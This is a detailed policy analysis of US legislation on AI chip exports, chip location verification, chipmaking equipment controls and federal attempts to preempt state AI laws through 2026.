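Most of these changes came early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, already listed audits and certifications as options. Under the certification option, an American company could vouch for chips in its own foreign data centres if it kept secure control of them. By late August, a draft amendment to the 2026 defense bill had moved the deadline to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

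Both versions require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and the committee text adds "to the maximum extent practicable". A Commerce Secretary could therefore accept paperwork from exporters or demand a regular signal from every chip. The version cleared in December 2026 still offers a choice, since Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

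The introduced bill would also require anyone with a licence or other authorization to export covered chips to tell BIS promptly if they receive credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been tampered with, including attempts to fake its location. The August draft kept a reporting duty but gave Commerce a year to impose it. The duty wouldn't achieve much without location checks, because sellers often hear nothing about a chip after delivery.

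The introduced bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. The department would have a year to study further mechanisms, such as ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing. If it decided that any were needed, it would have to require them within another two years.

### Measuring distance with a clock

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the most promising way to verify a chip's location remotely is to time its replies to a server. A trusted server at a known location pings the chip by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

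No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away by fibre. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A round trip would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre and about 13 by a radio link at the full speed of light, so the chip that replied is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

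If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China. But it could still be in Johor, behind a slow network. Signals rarely take the straightest route, and the chip needs time to compute its answer, so a long delay is only a reason to investigate. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. Servers in other cities can narrow the area further.

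The method is hard to fool because an operator can delay a reply, making a chip look farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner. A GPS receiver is far more precise, but IAPS considers its readings easier to falsify. The method also suits the committee's text better than it suits the original bill, because it is much better at showing that a chip isn't in China than at finding out where it is.

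Using response times to verify a chip's location works less well near China's border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. A thief who copied a chip's secret key could have another computer in Johor respond in its place. A chip that is switched off or offline doesn't respond, and it may have been smuggled, or it may be under repair or in storage.

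A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The Malaysian firm that rents its chips to Chinese engineers would pass every ping test, so restricting such rentals would require a rule on remote access.

### Counting the chips in person

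In an inventory check, an inspector goes to the data centre and compares serial numbers with the export records to see whether chips are missing. This works for chips that are switched off, and it doesn't depend on software or a secret key. But a check shows only which chips were there that day, and each visit takes staff and travel.

Rehman objects that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date could move chips or bring in borrowed ones. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem in its rules without going back to Congress.

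CSET compared the methods and preferred pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found pings cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, and more robust than inventory software or video inspections. It still recommended starting with a trial period in which companies choose their own method, after which BIS could require the best one. The committee's list of options would allow this approach, but it would also allow BIS to leave the choice to companies indefinitely.

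CSET also wants one organisation to stay responsible for each chip's location, even if the chip changes hands several times, and a third party certified by BIS to run the servers. Without the third party, companies would have to report on their own customers. More importantly, someone has to investigate the leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources, and missed pings won't help the agency if it can't send anyone to check on the chips.

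### A unanimous committee and no separate floor vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026, about a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the markup record on Congress Docket (2026) and *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, both give a recorded vote of 42–0. Huizenga said in the committee's announcement that the bill supported President Trump's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. The administration's help was a considerable advantage, because the White House had been fighting the GAIN AI Act four months earlier.

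The standalone bill does not appear to have had a floor vote in either chamber. The Senate sent S. 1705 to the Banking Committee, which doesn't appear to have voted on it. Huizenga instead tried to add the measure to the defense bill. He failed in 2025 and tried again in June 2026 with a draft amendment that kept the one-year deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, had not signalled support for the chip measures before he cleared them that December, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act therefore counts as advanced.

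### Back doors, shutdowns and cost

Nvidia's main public objection in 2025 was about security. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor gives hidden access to it.

A chip answers a location ping by signing a message, and the server needs no power to change what the chip is doing. There is still some risk, because attackers could target the new software and stored key. The bill as introduced requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities only for the later mechanisms, although the first requirement could also create some.

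The worry about shutdowns had more basis. Before the bill existed, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who became one of its sponsors, told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The introduced bill doesn't require this, but the study would include ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The House bill as introduced has neither protection, and adding them would address Nvidia's objection better than assurances from sponsors.

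Foreign customers may dislike a chip that reports to an American server, even if the message is harmless. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. The warning matters little commercially for chips that Nvidia can't sell to China anyway, but the bill would also cover the H200, which BIS may license for China. Buyers in friendly countries could have similar doubts. The sponsors answer that trustworthy tracking could let Commerce approve larger and faster shipments to partners. The introduced bill calls for the department to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee any.

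The industry also doubts that tracking will work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own people told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

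The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop". It adds that data-centre chips already transmit readings such as temperature and power use. Trade associations want proof at global scale first, but the group replies that nobody can produce such proof without deploying the system. The associations have a point about testing, because a prototype doesn't show how many false alarms a million chips would generate. CSET seems about right in concluding that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive but would have serious gaps.

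### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

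The software uses server data and, much like the ping method, communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS can use the results in audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

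Location checks are now hard to dismiss as infeasible, at least for cooperative customers. But Nvidia's policy does less than the bill could. It covers only Nvidia's chips and one class of buyer, and Nvidia can drop it at any time. Nvidia would also be checking on customers it wants to keep, a conflict of interest that CSET's independent operator would avoid. The policy could also miss smugglers who don't run a cloud company. The Super Micro case concerns a server maker, and a shell company that buys servers from a reseller could fall outside the new requirement.

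## The AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the 2027 defense bill

Congressional leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act to the 2027 defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review sales of weaker ones. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories use to make chips. The Senate's plans for the defense bill already included all three in July 2026, four months before a scandal at Nvidia drew new attention to chip exports. As of 8 December the two chambers had not voted on a final text, and one senator was warning that the MATCH Act might have to wait until 2027.

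### A ban on the best chips and a review of the rest

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, 11 days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Mast's draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20, which is much weaker than the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The bill would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review and potentially block a licence, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

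Mast's committee approved a revised text on 21 January 2026. It combined the review with a ban of at least two years on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who had led the GAIN AI Act, then wrote a Senate version. Warren announced it in February after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a vocal supporter of limits on chip sales to China (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)). Banks introduced it on 30 April as S. 4456, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. The bill's "countries of concern" include China, Iran, Russia, North Korea and Cuba (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

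The table compares the House committee's text with two later versions. The July terms come from Banks's own summary, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The December terms come from Faisal.

| | House committee, January 2026 | Senate version, July 2026 | Reported terms, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | banned for at least two years | banned for 18 months | banned for at least 18 months |
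| Less advanced AI chips | 30-day review by Congress | licence required, no blanket approvals, and Commerce must certify to Congress that exports meet certain conditions | 30-day window for Congress to block licences |
| Remote access | in a separate bill that the House had passed | one of the conditions Commerce must certify | provisions against Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad |

Banks's summary doesn't mention a 30-day window. Negotiators may have taken it from the House bill, or the summary may have left it out.

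If a Chinese cloud company ordered 5,000 B300s and 5,000 H200s, BIS would have to refuse the B300s, which are Blackwell chips. It would normally refuse them under current policy too, but the administration could no longer change that policy on its own.

Under the July terms, the H200s could still go to China, but only after the Commerce Department certified that the exports wouldn't undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act's, but the department would certify them instead of the seller, and American customers wouldn't get the right to buy the chips first. If the department wanted to approve a sale, it could probably find a way to certify it.

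The 30-day window may also be weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Government compares the House version to congressional review of arms sales, under which Congress can stop a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. A committee can't cancel a licence by itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without passing a law. If the chip bill works the same way, the review would delay and publicise H200 sales more often than it stopped them.

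The ban on Blackwell sales has more force, but the Senate shortened it from the House committee's two years to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the ban started then, it would end in June 2028, almost seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban would have covered nearly all of his remaining term.

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs the remote-access provision. It overlaps with the BIS rule of November 2026 but would give the restrictions Congress's backing. It is reportedly aimed at data centres abroad, so it may be narrower than the Remote Access Security Act, which also covers chips in the United States.

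### Machines for making chips

China can also get advanced chips by making them. Its factories depend on foreign equipment, especially lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. The Dutch company ASML is the leading supplier of these machines. The Netherlands has never let it sell China its best ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

The MATCH Act would cover an older kind of chipmaking machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). These machines use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A single exposure can print lines about 38 nanometres wide. To make finer patterns, a factory exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Chinese manufacturers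 have used this technique to make advanced processors without the best machines.

The United States can't simply order ASML, a Dutch company, to stop exporting its machines. But BIS already claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they didn't, the administration would have to apply US controls to their companies. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027.

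Equipment makers won two concessions in the negotiations, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. US officials would have to negotiate with key allies before imposing controls on them. Companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could also service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas the earlier text would have banned such work completely.

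The change on servicing could matter as much as the limits on sales. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, so a complete ban on servicing would gradually have shut down production lines that Chinese companies already own. With a permission system, officials could let ASML repair machines that make chips for cars but not those that make AI chips. If officials refused every request, ASML would have gained very little from the change.

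### From the Senate's July package to December

The three bills first joined the defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer on the floor. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a 15 July 2026 news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, says the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. It calls the bills' inclusion a sign of broad support among senior senators.

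The Senate couldn't vote on the package that week because Democrats had blocked debate on the defense bill the day before, over the war with Iran (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)) and the bill's cost. In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke), so the full chamber had apparently not passed the chip measures. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act by mid-October of the previous year.

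The House passed its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216–212. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines. The House had also attached the SAVE America Act, a bill on proof of citizenship for voters that Democrats oppose (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators had to settle that dispute too, since a defense bill normally needs some Democratic votes to pass the Senate. The chip measures could fail with the rest of the bill even if they had enough support themselves.

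Supporters spent the late summer and autumn trying to get the House and the White House to agree. In late August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to demand that they accept the "urgently needed bills" (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). The letter suggests that the House bill didn't already contain all three. In September Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on export controls while he was meeting China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

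Al-Eqtisadiah reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, with only minor changes, when Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave his consent on 3 December.

The agreement soon looked less final. Banks said on 5 December that the measures were "baked into" the defense bill, but two days later Scott said only that the three bills could accompany the next legislation that Congress passes and the president signs (EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026)). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might be left for 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. He still expected enough support for limits on advanced chip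 technology. Negotiators haven't necessarily dropped the bill, but Gallego's objection shows that senators still disagreed about it after Scott consented.

A House committee has approved versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, so both count as advanced. If Congress doesn't pass the MATCH Act before the 119th Congress ends in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the Nvidia scandal changed

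Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post for 11 days in November after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible violations of US export controls. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of connections to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

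House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, at the Senate Banking Committee hearing where he acknowledged the smuggling, he said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Scott opened the hearing by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

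By mid-November, International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) was reporting that support in both parties had grown because of the scandal. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also connected the two. But the scandal can't explain how the bills got into the Senate package in July, or why conservative groups were lobbying for them in August, because it wasn't public yet.

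It more plausibly explains why the bills got through the last stage of negotiations. The GAIN AI Act failed at that stage in 2025, after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Nvidia was much less able to repeat that lobbying while its chief executive was answering questions about smuggling. When Huang told senators that American companies should get the most advanced chips, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought a bill to give those companies priority. Scott's endorsement on the morning of the hearing also fits this explanation, although he may have been waiting for changes to the text.

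Banks said afterwards that the hearing had "made the case" for passing the bills now. Citing a poll for the Reagan National Defense Forum, he also said that more than 60% of Americans oppose sending China the best chips. The poll's figure of 64% was for people who thought semiconductor trade policy should give priority to keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI. Fewer people, 57%, supported strict limits on the most advanced chips, which is closer to what Banks described, and 36% opposed them. This is still a clear majority, but the IANS article gives no earlier figures to show whether the scandal changed anyone's mind.

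The hearing also led the committee to authorise a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). His department would decide how to track exported chips under the Chip Security Act and make the certifications under the AI OVERWATCH Act. Senators who doubt its enforcement of existing rules have a reason to want a statute, but these bills would leave much of the work to the same department.

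### Trump's position

Trump has repeatedly said that China should not be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips or its newer, more powerful Vera Rubin chips. Banks has used this to promote his bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". But Trump may not want Congress to make that policy compulsory, and he doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he supports the three bills.

Trump's advisers have sent mixed signals. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill in January. In July the administration had not publicly taken a position on any of the three bills. In November BIS issued its own rule on remote access. By December the bills had reached the stage at which the White House often asks for final changes. Trump also had reason to protect Huang, an ally he had telephoned twice during Huang's absence and helped return to his job.

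Any fight with the White House would probably be more about the H200 than Blackwell. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell sales, which Trump says he opposes, but its certifications and congressional review would also complicate the H200 sales he personally approved. It would be difficult for him to veto the defense bill over those requirements. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the 2021 defense bill.

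### Objections from chipmakers, allies and Beijing

The technology industry opposed all three bills in July. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. His preference for a "clean" defense bill, one without unrelated measures, is procedurally reasonable. A House committee voted on the chip bills, but if they were attached to the defense bill, neither full chamber would vote on them separately.

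The immediate cost to Nvidia is probably small because it had already stopped selling licensed H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. Still, it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and the rules for weaker chips could affect some of those sales. Other critics think the bill allows too much. Lawfare mentions an argument that the only sensible policy is to ban all AI chip exports to China.

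ASML has more to lose. China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. That estimate assumed a ban on servicing as well as sales, so it may be too high for the softened version of the bill. Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 December to try to stop the bill. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

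Supporters can reply that the 150 days allow time for consultation, and that American limits achieve little if a Chinese factory can buy the same kind of machine from the Netherlands or Japan. But a government that knows the United States will impose controls anyway has little to negotiate about. The Netherlands already requires licences to export ASML's immersion machines, and the United States needs Dutch help to enforce any new limits. The MATCH Act could lead to stricter rules but make that help harder to get.

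Beijing's complaint is broader. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said in July that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest, Chow reported. The MATCH Act is meant to slow China's production of advanced chips, so its sponsors are unlikely to be persuaded. The complaint is stronger where DUV machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, including some chips that foreign companies buy. The permission system for servicing could reduce that disruption.

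Losing the MATCH Act would also weaken the case for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Sacks has long argued that cutting off Nvidia's sales helps Huawei by leaving the Chinese market to it. The best answer is that Huawei can't fill the gap if its suppliers lack the machines to make enough good chips. If Congress banned Blackwell sales but put off equipment controls for another year, Chinese companies would have more reason to buy domestic chips, and Chinese chipmakers would have more time to buy the machines to make them.

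## Attempts to override state AI laws

States can't set their own export policy, but they can regulate AI developers unless Congress stops them. Several passed AI laws while the federal oversight bills stalled. In response, AI companies and the Trump administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. Congress refused twice in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order that December and sent Congress recommendations in March 2026, but neither could override a state law without legislation.

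### Why preemption became tied to federal oversight

Developers want one national rule. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company could comply with 50 sets of regulations (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A company in that position might accept a moderate federal rule if it replaced the state ones.

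Many lawmakers would override state AI laws in exchange for a federal standard, but not without one. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that a federal standard that displaced state laws "would be one thing", but that a ban without one meant telling states to do nothing until Congress worked out what it wanted. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, also didn't want to remove state laws without "a really thoughtful framework" to replace them. Both remarks appear in Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Preemption is therefore the main thing supporters of federal oversight can offer the industry, and they lose that leverage if Congress grants preemption without a federal standard.

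### The state laws at stake

Three state laws regulate frontier developers directly: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

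| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force since January 2026 | enacted | passed by the legislature in May 2026, awaiting the governor's signature in June |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
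| Outside audits | not required | not required | required |
| Filings on who owns the company | not required | required | required |

None of the three was in force when Congress first considered preemption. The debate in 2025 was mostly about deepfakes, children's safety and discrimination.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The full text is in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

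The moratorium exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties and laws meant mainly to make AI easier to use. The drafters also tried to exempt general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but they joined the conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a general law qualified only if its main purpose was also to make AI easier to use. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its own computer systems. The section put no duties on AI developers, so it would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones.

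Under the moratorium, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim couldn't have sued under a state deepfake law, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium, and her list of threatened laws relies on a broad reading of it. The list includes bans on rent-setting algorithms, Maryland's rules for AI bought by its own agencies, and the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that states could also lose control over data centres, because the text defined an AI system to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that uses AI.

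The House committee rejected an amendment to remove the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, and the House passed the bill on 22 May with 215 Republican votes. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* counts these as 215 votes for the moratorium. Formally they were, but members were voting on the president's entire tax bill.

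The Senate was considering the package under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He said the condition applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new funds. Cantwell said the Commerce Department could also have taken back money from the existing $42.45 billion programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

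Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices, though critics said those laws would lose the exemption if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of 30 June. She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

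Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99–1 after four in the morning on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove his own measure once he had lost. He said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, an opponent, agreed that it had seemed able to pass hours earlier. Republicans held 53 seats. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it, and the other Republicans had no reason to publicly support a measure that would fail.

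### Preemption in the 2026 defense bill

Supporters tried again in September 2025, when Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced H.R. 5388, a separate bill that combined a temporary moratorium with a federal AI plan (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, 2025). Cruz published a framework that month in which he promised to prevent "burdensome" state rules, but he didn't say what federal standard would replace them, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*.

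In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered using the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 to preempt state AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea and called for "one Federal Standard", and his AI adviser David Sacks led the lobbying for it. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted preemption, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025).

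MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had put preemption in its version of the bill and that Scalise had released no text. Bloomberg reported that some drafts in circulation contained a narrow set of federal standards. But without a public text, a senator who wanted a federal substitute for state laws couldn't tell whether the proposal included one.

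The opposition again crossed party lines. Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey wrote to fellow Democrats opposing the idea, and 36 attorneys general did the same in a letter to congressional leaders (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech". Members of the armed services committees also resisted, including Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who thought Congress should borrow good ideas from the states for a national policy.

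On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. He called it something "you have to build a separate coalition on", PYMNTS reported. The final text of the bill, released five days later, included neither preemption nor the GAIN AI Act.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, days after the defense bill text appeared. Under the order, states risk federal lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation*. The Justice Department set up a task force to bring the lawsuits. The order also directed the Commerce Department to evaluate state laws and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

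The order also started work on a proposal for Congress. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions address three of the main complaints about the moratorium.

An executive order can't block state AI laws as the moratorium would have. Only Congress can preempt state laws, said Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. He thought the federal government would probably lose if it sued states for interfering with interstate commerce. He added that AI companies would have a better claim to bring such cases but hadn't brought any. The threat to withhold funding may influence states more, since they expected to share about $21 billion left over from the broadband programme.

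Hall thought the order's real purpose was to make state legislators hesitate. It may have worked on some, but Illinois legislators passed SB 315 five months after it was issued.

### The White House framework and Cantwell's reply

The White House released the proposal on 20 March 2026 as a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence with 27 recommendations. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026), including laws that regulate how companies develop AI. Existing agencies would handle oversight, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The framework isn't binding and included no bill text. It was more specific than the defense-bill effort but still offered no new federal regulator in exchange for preempting state laws.

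A week later, Cantwell, who had led the Democratic side in both 2025 fights, said the framework "identifies key areas to address" and that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". She wanted one that gave the public "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use". She didn't reject the framework, but she didn't endorse any of the recommendations either.

Her answer mattered because an ordinary bill, unlike the budget package, would need at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) called her statement the first credible sign that a deal was possible, but also reported deep scepticism among House Democratic leaders. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so from January preemption will need Democratic consent in the House too. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,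 expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard.

### What a patchwork costs, and who else would regulate

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). The estimate counts cheaper government purchases and extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, not companies' compliance costs, so it depends heavily on how much of that boom state laws would prevent.

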